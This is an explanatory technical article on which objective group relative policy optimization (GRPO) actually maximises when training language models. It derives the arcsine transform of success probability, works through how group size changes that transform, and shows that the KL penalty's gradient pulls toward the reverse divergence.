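# What objective does GRPO optimise? Formal analyses of group relative policy optimization

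## What is GRPO, and why ask which objective it optimises?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training large language models. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers from the model and scores them. It then changes the model's parameters so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and answers scoring below it become less likely.

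Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They wanted to save memory and computation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm at the time, trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average score instead. The algorithm became widely known a year later through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for which DeepSeek applied it to a base model with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. During training, that model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

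By November 2026, *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) described GRPO as a cornerstone of training models to reason, with a fast-growing family of variants. GRPO has also spread well beyond mathematics. Xiaomi released GRPO baselines for several domains of agent work with *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) uses GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to control simulated robots by writing code, with 16 task instances per iteration and 8 attempts at each. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) takes its scores from rubrics because the tasks have no answer that a program could check.

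### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model also defines a probability distribution over complete answers. This distribution is the policy, π(o|q), where q is the prompt and o the answer. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, note that treating each answer as a single choice makes training a bandit problem, in which each choice earns one reward and there are no later choices to plan for. Most of the theory of GRPO treats answers this way.

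In the simplest case, the reward r(q, o) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual sources of such rewards: comparing the answer with a known solution, running generated code against tests, and checking that the output obeys a format. With these pass-or-fail rewards, the expected reward on a prompt is the success probability p(q), the total probability that the policy gives to correct answers. Rewards in actual training can be more complicated. *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a trained reward model, and *DeepSeek-R1* added a format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight.

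To raise the expected reward by gradient ascent one needs its gradient with respect to the parameters θ. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this comes out as an average over the policy's own samples:

∇θ E[r(q, o)] = E[ r(q, o) ∇θ log π_θ(o|q) ]

The factor ∇θ log π_θ(o|q) is the direction in parameter space that makes answer o more likely, and the reward r sets how far to move in that direction. The policy gradient is the average of their product over sampled answers. A baseline is any number that does not depend on the sampled answer. Subtracting one from r does not change the average, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and so the direction terms average to zero. A good baseline makes the estimate vary much less from sample to sample.

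### One GRPO step

Each GRPO step freezes a copy of the current model, the old policy π_old, and samples G answers from it for every prompt in the batch. *DeepSeekMath* used G = 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16; 8 is also common.

Next it scores the answers and standardises the scores within each group. The result is the standardised advantage of answer i:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

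Take a group of eight in which two answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433 (dividing by G inside the square root, not by G − 1). Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. With pass-or-fail rewards there are never more than two values in a group, and both follow from the number of correct answers k. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G, from which the other rows follow:

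| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

A lone success among seven failures gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure among seven successes gets a negative advantage of the same size. If all eight responses get the same reward, the formula gives 0/0, which is set to 0 by convention, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of that step.

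The third stage is the parameter update. The answers came from π_old, but as soon as the parameters move, the policy in training is no longer π_old. GRPO corrects for this with an importance weight, the ratio ρ_i = π_θ(o_i|q)/π_old(o_i|q). Averaging ρ times any quantity over samples from the old policy gives that quantity's average under the new one. The correction gets unreliable when the two policies drift apart, so GRPO borrows a safeguard from PPO known as clipping, which replaces ρ_i A_i with

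min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

where clip(x, a, b) moves x to the nearer end of the interval from a to b if x lies outside it. Mroueh separates the cases. For a positive advantage the expression equals A_i · min(ρ_i, 1 + ε), and for a negative one A_i · max(ρ_i, 1 − ε). With ε = 0.2, a correct answer in the group above pushes the parameters until it is 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled, and then stops pushing. A wrong answer stops once its ratio has fallen below 0.8. If an answer has moved in the undesired direction, clipping leaves its gradient alone.

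How much clipping matters depends on the settings. The *DeepSeekMath* run made one update per batch of samples, and the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, so the clip could never take effect. *DeepSeek-R1* set ε to 10 in its first reinforcement learning stage, which puts the lower limit at −9, and a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

Finally GRPO subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. With all the parts in place, each step maximises

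J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i ( min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_i ) ]

where D_i is the penalty on answer i and β its weight. This is the whole-answer form printed in *DeepSeek-R1*. The original form in *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio, the clip and the penalty to each token and averages over the length of the answer. When the parameters have been updated, the new model becomes the old policy and the cycle starts again.

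### The penalty and the two KL divergences

The penalty is built on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is not symmetric, so there are two of them:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_o π(o|q) log( π(o|q) / π_ref(o|q) )

KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ_o π_ref(o|q) log( π_ref(o|q) / π(o|q) )

KL(π‖π_ref) averages over answers from the trained policy π, while KL(π_ref‖π) averages over answers from the reference policy π_ref. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and training raises the probability of the right one from 25% under the reference policy to 99%. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is 1.32 and KL(π_ref‖π) is 2.89. If the trained policy stopped giving the wrong answer entirely, KL(π‖π_ref) would rise only to log 4, about 1.39, but KL(π_ref‖π) would become infinite. Penalising KL(π_ref‖π) therefore rules out dropping any answer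 that the reference policy gives, whereas the KL(π‖π_ref) penalty for doing so is finite.

The term "reverse KL" is used for two different divergences. It commonly means KL(π‖π_ref), as in the online note *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*, which makes KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL. KL(π‖π_ref) is the penalty in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that trains on a reward model learned from people's preferences. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) instead call KL(π‖π_ref) the "direct" divergence and KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" one, so a reader comparing papers has to go by the formula.

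DeepSeek's researchers meant to penalise KL(π‖π_ref), and estimated it from samples with

D_i = x_i − log x_i − 1, where x_i = π_ref(o_i|q)/π_θ(o_i|q)

The penalty is zero when the two policies give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise. If the samples came from π_θ, x_i would average to 1 and the first and last terms would cancel, leaving KL(π‖π_ref). Vojnovic and Yun found that because the samples come from π_old instead, the penalty's gradient is not the gradient of the divergence it estimates.

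The value of β varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, and the rubric experiments of 2026 used 0.1. Lambert notes in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that many people who train reasoning models now switch the penalty off. GRPO is therefore used both with and without the penalty, and these are separate cases for the theory.

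### Why the loss is not the objective

*DeepSeekMath* presents J(θ) as the objective that GRPO maximises. This is accurate within a single step but not over a whole training run, because J changes at every step along with π_old and the advantages computed from π_old's answers.

The value of J also doesn't track how good the model is. Without the penalty, J is zero at the start of a step, because every ratio is 1 and the advantages in a group sum to zero by construction (in the group of eight, two times 1.73 cancels six times 0.58). This is true whether the model solves 5% of its prompts or 95%. The same thing happens with simpler policy-gradient methods. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, warns beginners that such a loss is useful only for its gradient at the current parameters, with data sampled from the current policy, and that it has no connection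 to performance after that first gradient step.

GRPO changes the model only because the mean and the standard deviation in J stay frozen while the policy changes. Recomputing them for every candidate policy would not repair J, because the expected reward minus itself is zero under any policy, so J would be a constant with no gradient.

The frozen loss does supply a direction for each update. Subtracting the group mean leaves that direction the same on average, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G, as Gong and colleagues note, which the learning rate can absorb. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, multiplies each prompt's step by a factor that changes with the prompt's current success probability. The resulting updates still increase some objective, but it is not the average success rate, and nobody wrote it down when designing the algorithm. Davis and Recht (2025) make the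 general point in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that designers usually justify their choice of advantage as a way to reduce noise, when in fact the choice determines the objective.

The choice of objective matters because a language model has one set of parameters for all its prompts, and the objective determines how much weight a gain on a hard prompt gets relative to a gain on an easy one. When there is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the objective also determines how much reward the model gives up to stay near it. For a single prompt without a penalty, the choice hardly matters, because, as Davis and Recht point out, maximising any increasing function of the success probability is the same problem.

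### Two ways to find the objective

Davis and Recht look for a function whose gradient equals the expected update. They consider objectives of the form E_q[h(p(q))], where the prompt-level transform h is an increasing function of the success probability p(q). Plain policy gradient has h(p) = p. For GRPO without the penalty, h is close to the arcsine of the square root of p.

An update rule need not be the gradient of any function, so a search for the objective it optimises can fail. Many policy-gradient algorithms leave out a discount factor that the underlying theorem requires. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the expected update without this factor need not be the gradient of any function, and that on some tasks it drives the policy towards the worst one possible. GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards and no penalty avoids this problem because its expected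 step on a prompt is ∇p(q) times a factor that depends only on p(q), and integrating that factor gives an objective.

Vojnovic and Yun, who keep the penalty, instead study the policies that the update leaves unchanged. They call a policy stationary if it maximises J when it also serves as π_old. They omit clipping, arguing that small steps keep the ratio inside the clipping interval. Given the reward, the reference policy and β, one can then solve for the stationary policies and see how each combines the reward with the reference policy.

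A stationary policy need not be a good one. Without the penalty, for example, a policy that never answers correctly is stationary, because every answer in a group gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't change the policy. Even if we know which policies are stationary, we still don't know which of them training will reach, or whether it will reach any. Mroueh partly addresses this for pass-or-fail rewards with the exact KL(π‖π_ref) as the penalty, by maximising each step's objective exactly, using the result as the next old policy, and tracking the success probability from one step to the next.

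## What does GRPO maximise without its KL penalty?

With pass-or-fail rewards, no KL penalty and a large group, GRPO performs gradient ascent on 2·arcsin(√p(q)) averaged over prompts, where p(q) is the probability of success on prompt q. The arcsine comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Groups in training are often small, and for small groups the exact function of p(q) is much closer to p(q) than the arcsine is.

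### Deriving the arcsine

Fix one prompt q and write p for p(q). Assume that the answers come from the current policy, so that every importance ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect, as at the first update after sampling. Assume also that the group is so large that its mean and standard deviation match those of the policy itself. For a reward of 0 or 1 these are p and √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh writes out the two advantages that result:

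A = √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer

A = −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong answer

At p = 0.25 they are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as in a group of eight with two correct answers. The expected update on the prompt is the average of the advantage times the direction that makes the answer more likely:

E[ (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) · ∇ log π(o|q) ]

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it comes out of the average, and the numerator splits in two:

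= 1/√(p(1 − p)) · ( E[ r ∇ log π(o|q) ] − p · E[ ∇ log π(o|q) ] )

The second average is zero, as it is for any baseline, and the first is the plain policy gradient, ∇p. That leaves

= ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

What remains is to find a function of p whose derivative is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The derivative of arcsin(x) is 1/√(1 − x²), so with x = √p the chain rule gives

d/dp [ 2 arcsin(√p) ] = 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

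The expected update is therefore ∇[2 arcsin(√p)], and averaging over prompts gives the objective

E_q[ 2 arcsin(√p(q)) ]

*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes E_q[∇p(q)], the gradient of the average success rate, as the ideal gradient. GRPO multiplies each prompt's term by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time, 3.33 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 4.59 at 5% or 95%. Raising a success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to GRPO's objective, compared with 0.10 for raising one from 50% to 55%.

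Only the last step of the derivation needs pass-or-fail rewards, because it requires the standard deviation to be a function of the mean. With graded rewards, the expected update still divides the gradient of the mean reward by the standard deviation, but two policies can have the same mean reward and different standard deviations. The last step then fails, and in general no function has this update as its gradient.

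Davis and Recht published the result in a note dated 16 October 2025. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) reached it the same month in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, while studying how to train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to argue against mixing a KL penalty into the reward before standardising it, and credits *Reinforce-Ada*, an earlier paper on adaptive sampling, with also noting the arcsine. According to *Reinforce-Ada*, Davis and Recht's note appeared at the same time as the second version of the *Reinforce-Ada* preprint.

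*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a different derivation of GRPO's advantage. It starts from the average of log p(q), whose gradient on one prompt is ∇p/p, and spreads a fixed budget of samples over the prompts to minimise the noise in the gradient estimate. If gradients have similar size across prompts, the best number of answers for a prompt is proportional to √((1 − p)/p). Under that allocation, each answer's r − p is multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the product is GRPO's advantage up to a constant factor.

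The same advantage formula can therefore optimise different objectives, depending on how the training run chooses its samples. If every prompt gets equally many answers, the updates add up to the gradient of the arcsine objective. If hard prompts get more answers, in the proportion that Xiong and colleagues derive, and each answer counts equally, the sum is the gradient of the average logarithm. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that including prompts at a rate that depends on their success probability changes the transform. Some GRPO variants discard groups in which all answers got the same reward, but this only rescales the objective, because those groups contribute nothing to the updates.

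### The family of transforms

The same calculation works for other ways of turning rewards into advantages. Whatever weight w(p) ends up in front of ∇p, the transform h is the function whose derivative is w. With large groups the main cases are:

| Method | Multiplier on each answer's direction | Weight on ∇p | Transform h(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient (REINFORCE) | r | 1 | p |
| Leave-one-out baseline | r − mean reward of the other answers | 1 | p |
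| GRPO | (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 arcsin(√p) |
| Rejection sampling | 1/p if correct, 0 if wrong | 1/p | log p |
| Dividing by the variance | (r − p)/(p(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | log(p/(1 − p)) |

REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992, is the basic policy gradient method. Its leave-one-out version subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group as a baseline, which leaves the objective unchanged. GRPO subtracts the mean of the full group, which gives the leave-one-out advantage up to a constant factor. Thrampoulidis and colleagues therefore describe GRPO as the leave-one-out method applied to a surrogate reward of 2 arcsin(√p).

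Rejection sampling means sampling answers, discarding the wrong ones and fine-tuning on the rest. The average gradient over correct answers is ∇p/p, which is ∇ log p. To maximise exactly log p, the trainer has to keep sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers. The more usual procedure samples G answers and skips the prompt if none is correct. Differentiating Davis and Recht's formula for that case gives ∇p a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^G)/p, which is the logarithm's weight, 1/p, times the probability that at least one of the G answers is correct. For G = 1 the weight is 1 and the objective is p, so the usual procedure maximises log p only in the limit of large G.

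GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Dividing by the variance instead gives log-odds, the last row. Like the arcsine, log-odds gives success rates of 5% and 95% the same weight, but its weight rises much more steeply as the success rate moves away from 50%: it is 4 at 50% and 21 at 5%.

One can also reverse the calculation to find the weights that make GRPO maximise a chosen increasing transform h of the success rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues multiply GRPO's advantages by h′(p̂)·√(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the fraction of correct answers in the group, so that a trainer can reuse existing GRPO code. To train for pass@k, for example, one takes h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, whose derivative, k(1 − p)^(k − 1), puts much more weight on prompts with low success rates. Davis and Recht have a related construction for finite groups, which matches any polynomial transform exactly, provided the group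 is at least as large as the polynomial's degree.

### The arcsine as a length

The arcsine has a geometric meaning. A pass-or-fail outcome with success probability p can be plotted as the point (√p, √(1 − p)). The squares of the coordinates sum to 1, so as p goes from 0 to 1 the point moves along a quarter of the unit circle. Its angle from the vertical axis is ψ = arcsin(√p), which goes from 0 to π/2.

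Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter. One graded answer carries information 1/(p(1 − p)) about the success rate p. Okonkwo and colleagues note that its information about ψ is 4 everywhere on the arc. The Fisher–Rao distance between two success rates is the integral of the square root of the information between them. For p, that square root is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is exactly GRPO's weight, so the distance between p and p′ is 2|ψ − ψ′|. GRPO's transform of a prompt is therefore the Fisher–Rao distance between its current success rate and zero.

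This distance measures how easy it is to tell two success rates apart from samples. Going from 5% to 10% covers the same distance as going from 50% to about 59.6%, so both improvements take roughly the same number of answers to detect. Statisticians have long used the arcsine for this purpose because an estimate of ψ from n answers has a variance of about 1/(4n) whatever the true success rate, unless that rate is very close to 0 or 1.

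Okonkwo and colleagues describe GRPO's expected update as uniform in arc length because it gives every prompt the same weight on ∇ψ, except in two boundary zones about 1/√G wide. Only the weight is uniform, and ∇ψ still differs between prompts. If a prompt's success rate p is a logistic function of a single parameter, then ∇ψ is ½√(p(1 − p)), which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the model still learns slowly on prompts it almost always fails or almost always solves.

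The geometry explains why this function appears, because dividing by the standard deviation amounts to measuring success in units of its own sampling noise. It doesn't give a reason to want the sum of these distances to be large. Without the division, updates are uniform in p instead, which is no less coherent as an aim.

### What one group contributes

The derivation above averaged over infinitely many answers. Bay and Yearick prove an identity that holds exactly for a single group of any size. Let k of the G answers be correct, with at least one correct and one wrong. Write d_i for the direction ∇ log π(o_i|q) of answer i, d₊ for the average direction of the correct answers and d₋ for that of the wrong ones. Then

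(1/G) Σ_i A_i d_i = σ (d₊ − d₋), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G

where σ is the group's standard deviation. The proof takes two lines. A correct answer's advantage is (G − k)/(Gσ) and a wrong one's is −k/(Gσ). There are k correct answers and G − k wrong ones, so both averages get the same coefficient, k(G − k)/(G²σ), one with a plus sign and the other with a minus. Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², the coefficient is σ.

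In the group of eight with two correct answers, σ is 0.433, and the step is 0.433 times the difference between the average correct direction and the average wrong one. Adding a constant to all rewards changes nothing, because subtracting the group mean cancels it. Without the division by the standard deviation, the coefficient is σ², so the step shrinks to 0.1875 times the same difference.

At first sight this identity clashes with the weight 1/√(p(1 − p)). The coefficient σ is largest when the group splits evenly, while the weight is smallest at p = 0.5. The two numbers multiply different things. The gradient of the success probability already contains the contrast between right and wrong answers:

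∇p = p(1 − p) · (average correct direction − average wrong direction)

Multiplying ∇p by 1/√(p(1 − p)) therefore leaves √(p(1 − p)) in front of the contrast, which is σ for a large group. For the same contrast, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets a smaller step than one it solves half the time, but the difference is proportionally smaller than under plain policy gradient. Bay and Yearick call σ the size of the update, which is true when the contrast has length 1, as in their one-parameter model. In a real network, the length of the contrast also varies between prompts.

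The update can also be read as separating two distributions. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses the rewards to define one distribution over answers with above-average reward and another over answers with below-average reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, the first covers the correct answers and the second covers the wrong ones. The paper's training loss, f-GRPO, estimates an f-divergence between the two, which is one of a family of measures of difference that includes KL divergence in either direction. The paper proves that, in the limit of large groups, the optimised loss at each round is proportional to the negative of that divergence.

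No answer is both above and below the average, so the two distributions never overlap, and the theorem gives the divergence between them the same value at every round. Like the frozen GRPO loss, this value doesn't track how good the model is. The theorem separately guarantees that the mean reward always ends up above that of the reference policy. For suitable choices of the divergence and its link function, the mean reward also rises at every round until the policy gives only answers with the highest reward.

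The theorem is about f-GRPO, which divides out the sampling probabilities, whereas GRPO's averages d₊ and d₋ weight each answer by how often the policy samples it. f-GRPO also compares the policy with the reference policy through the term β log(π/π_ref), so it needs a positive β. For GRPO without the KL penalty, the objective is still the arcsine, though the divergence helps to picture the contrast d₊ − d₋.

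### The transform for small groups

Averaging the identity over random groups gives the expected update for a finite group, which can be compared with its large-group value. Bay and Yearick compute this average exactly under their one-parameter model by summing over the possible numbers of correct answers. At G = 8 and p = 0.05, the expected update is 0.54 of its large-group value, mainly because 66% of such groups contain no correct answer and contribute nothing.

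For larger groups the fraction is approximately 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)). At G = 8 and p = 0.05 this gives 0.67, which is too high because the approximation mishandles groups whose rewards are all equal. Using the exact sum, Bay and Yearick find that a group needs 11 answers to reach 95% of the limiting update at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%.

A small group also has an exact transform of its own, which Davis and Recht derive as follows. Pick one answer and let s be the number of correct answers among the G − 1 others. If the picked answer is correct, the group has s + 1 correct answers and the advantage is √((G − s − 1)/(s + 1)). If it is wrong, the group has s correct answers and the advantage is −√(s/(G − s)). Write c_s for the gap between the two:

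c_s = √((G − s − 1)/(s + 1)) + √(s/(G − s))

Only the gap matters, since a constant added to both advantages averages out. Given s, the answer's expected contribution is c_s ∇p. The number s follows a binomial distribution, so the weight on ∇p is

w_G(p) = Σ_s c_s · C(G − 1, s) · p^s (1 − p)^(G − 1 − s), with s running from 0 to G − 1

Integrating over p gives the transform:

h_G(p) = (1/G) Σ_s c_s · I_p(s + 1, G − s)

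Here I_p is the regularised incomplete beta function, and I_p(s + 1, G − s) is the probability that at least s + 1 of G answers are correct. GRPO with a finite group therefore maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of getting at least one answer right, at least two, and so on up to all G.

For G = 2, the smallest case, the formula gives c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 1, so the weight is (1 − p) + p = 1 and the transform is p. GRPO with pairs of answers therefore maximises the plain success rate rather than an arcsine transform of it. A pair contributes only if one answer is right and the other wrong, and every such pair has a standard deviation of ½, so GRPO is dividing by a constant. The same happens at G = 3, where every mixed group has a standard deviation of 0.471 and the transform is √2·p. The transform first becomes nonlinear at G = 4, and only slightly, where the weight is 1.62 at p = 0.5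 and 1.73 at p = 0 and p = 1.

Evaluating w_G(p) for common group sizes shows how slowly the arcsine emerges. The weights are the same at p and 1 − p.

| Success rate | Weight on ∇p, G = 8 | Weight on ∇p, G = 16 | Limit for large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 2.03 | 2.20 | 2.31 |
| 10% | 2.33 | 2.85 | 3.33 |
| 5% | 2.47 | 3.27 | 4.59 |
| 1% | 2.61 | 3.73 | 10.05 |

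In the limit of large groups, GRPO gives a small gain in success rate 2.3 times as much weight on a prompt solved 5% of the time as on one solved 50% of the time. The ratio is 1.7 with 16 answers per group and 1.3 with 8. The limiting weight grows without bound as the success rate approaches zero, but with G answers per group the weight can't exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for G = 8.

The arcsine is a fairly good approximation for the original *DeepSeekMath* run, which used 64 answers per prompt. For the common group size of 8, a slightly curved function of p is more accurate. In larger groups, with up to 512 answers per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation can multiply a step by about 22.6. Xiong and colleagues removed the division from their method because they feared that such factors would destabilise training.

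GRPO implementations also add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The formulas above set ε to zero. Davis and Recht plot the transform for several values of ε and find that it becomes closer to linear in p as ε increases. This is expected, because a large ε outweighs the differences in standard deviation between prompts.

### Does the choice of transform matter?

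The choice of transform does not change the best policy for a single prompt, and Davis and Recht extend this result to many prompts. If the model is expressive enough to put all its probability on correct answers for every prompt at once, the policy that does so is best under every increasing transform, and the choice can affect only how training gets there. They compare this to logistic loss and hinge loss, two standard classification losses that are minimised by the same classifiers when the data are cleanly separable.

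The argument fails when prompts compete for shared parameters. Consider two prompts, A and B, and suppose that every point gained on A costs two points on B, so that p_B = 0.6 − 2p_A. The transforms then lead to different policies:

| Transform | Success on A | Success on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| GRPO, G = 8 or G = 16 | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 2 arcsin(√p) | 6.7% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
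| log-odds | 12.9% | 34.2% | 23.5% |
| log p | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |

Plain policy gradient gives up success on A because any gain there causes a larger loss on B. The large-group limit of GRPO keeps some success on A, which lowers the average. GRPO with 8 or 16 answers reaches the same result as plain policy gradient, since its weight on A never rises to twice its weight on B. With 64 answers, it would move towards A from the point where the success rate is 5% on A and 50% on B. In this example, the group size, which people usually choose for reasons of cost, determines which policy is best.

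Real training sets contain thousands of prompts, and nobody knows how gains on one trade off against losses on another. Bay and Yearick estimate how much the weights could shift emphasis between prompts in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the objective's gradient that comes from extreme prompts, those a model almost always or almost never solves, from 13.9% to 24.7%. This sizeable shift is calculated from solve rates and does not directly measure the effect on a trained model.

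Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform over the plain success rate. They add that the effect of a transform on many prompts is hard to predict and that the best choice will depend on the task.

The main theoretical argument for GRPO's division by the standard deviation is that it speeds up training. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, start from the curvature of p(q), meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. Long steps overshoot where the curvature is high, so the standard advice is to make the step inversely proportional to the curvature. They study a simplified model in which each prompt has exactly one correct answer and the probability of an answer depends on θ through fixed features. In that model they prove that, close to the current parameters, the curvature is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)), the standard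 deviation that GRPO divides by. Dividing by this upper estimate gives longer steps on prompts where the curvature is low and shorter steps where it is high.

Ge and colleagues turn this into a convergence guarantee, which bounds how large the gradient can still be after T steps. The bound for GRPO is the bound for plain policy gradient multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO's bound is smaller when that average is below 0.4, the standard deviation at a success rate of 20% or 80%. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that training is faster, but Ge and colleagues also measure these quantities in real runs.

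The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The proof for GRPO assumes that the features of different prompts are orthogonal, so a step on one prompt leaves all the others unchanged. Under that assumption, the transforms differ only in the path that training takes, which Davis and Recht allow for. Ge and colleagues therefore keep the plain success rate as the goal and treat division by the reward standard deviation as an adaptive step size. That view no longer holds when prompts interfere, because the weighted steps don't add up to the gradient of the average success rate. Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that picks prompts in proportion to their current reward standard deviation. This keeps the expected update aligned with the plain gradient, and they prove a guarantee for it without assuming orthogonality.

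Their experiments on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH give modest support for dividing by the standard deviation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, standardising within each prompt beat both standardising across all prompts and not standardising. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when standard deviations differed more between prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods did not differ significantly.

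Xiong and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics training with up to 32 sampled answers per prompt. Including the standard deviation slightly changed the course of training but left the final performance almost the same. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the objective, because the optimiser rescales the steps again before they reach the parameters. Still, the measured differences between maximising p and maximising GRPO's transform of p have been small, and the clearest ones are in how fast performance improves during training.

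## What does GRPO's KL penalty push the policy towards?

GRPO's penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. On average its value is KL(π‖π_ref), the divergence that DeepSeek's researchers meant to penalise, but its gradient is that of the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π). This result holds for a penalty on whole answers, whereas implementations apply the penalty to each token, which leaves out part of the effect of moving away from the reference policy. By 2026 many training runs omit the penalty.

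### The value and the gradient

The KL penalty on a sampled answer o is u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref(o|q)/π(o|q). Its average over answers sampled from π is KL(π‖π_ref), because u averages 1.

Training uses the gradient of the penalty. The reference policy doesn't change, so ∇u = −u ∇log π and ∇(−log u) = ∇log π. Each sampled answer therefore contributes

∇(u − log u − 1) = (1 − u) ∇log π

To average this over samples from π, note that ∇log π alone averages to zero, and that in the remaining term the factor π cancels:

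E_π[ (1 − u) ∇log π ] = −Σ_o π_ref(o|q) ∇log π(o|q) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

The last step holds because KL(π_ref‖π) depends on π only through −log π. Vojnovic and Yun reached the same result by differentiating with respect to the probabilities themselves, and found it unclear whether DeepSeek intended it.

The value and the gradient come apart because the average penalty depends on the parameters in two ways. Moving the parameters changes the penalty D on each answer, and it also changes how often the policy gives that answer. The full gradient has a term for each:

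E_π[ ∇D + D ∇log π ] = E_π[ (1 − u) ∇log π + (u − log u − 1) ∇log π ] = E_π[ −log u · ∇log π ]

This is the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). Training code differentiates D on answers it has already sampled, so it computes only ∇D and omits the other term.

The two gradients thus differ only in the number that multiplies each answer's direction. A positive multiplier makes the answer less likely:

| Answer's probability compared with the reference | u | GRPO's penalty: 1 − u | KL(π‖π_ref): −log u |
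|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| Twice as high | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10% higher | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| The same | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half as high | 2 | −1 | −0.69 |
| 100 times lower | 100 | −99 | −4.61 |

The columns agree near the reference policy, so the choice of divergence matters only once the policy has moved far from it. Then GRPO's push against an answer that has become more common never exceeds 1, but its push towards an answer that has become rare has no limit.

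### Answers that the reference policy rarely gives

Suppose the reference policy gives the correct answer once in a million samples, and training raises that to one in two while halving the probability of everything else. KL(π‖π_ref) is then 6.2 and KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.69. If the reference policy had given the answer once in a trillion samples, KL(π‖π_ref) would be 13.1, while KL(π_ref‖π) would still be 0.69. KL(π_ref‖π) measures how much probability the policy has taken away from the reference policy's usual answers, so it barely depends on how unlikely the new answer used to be.

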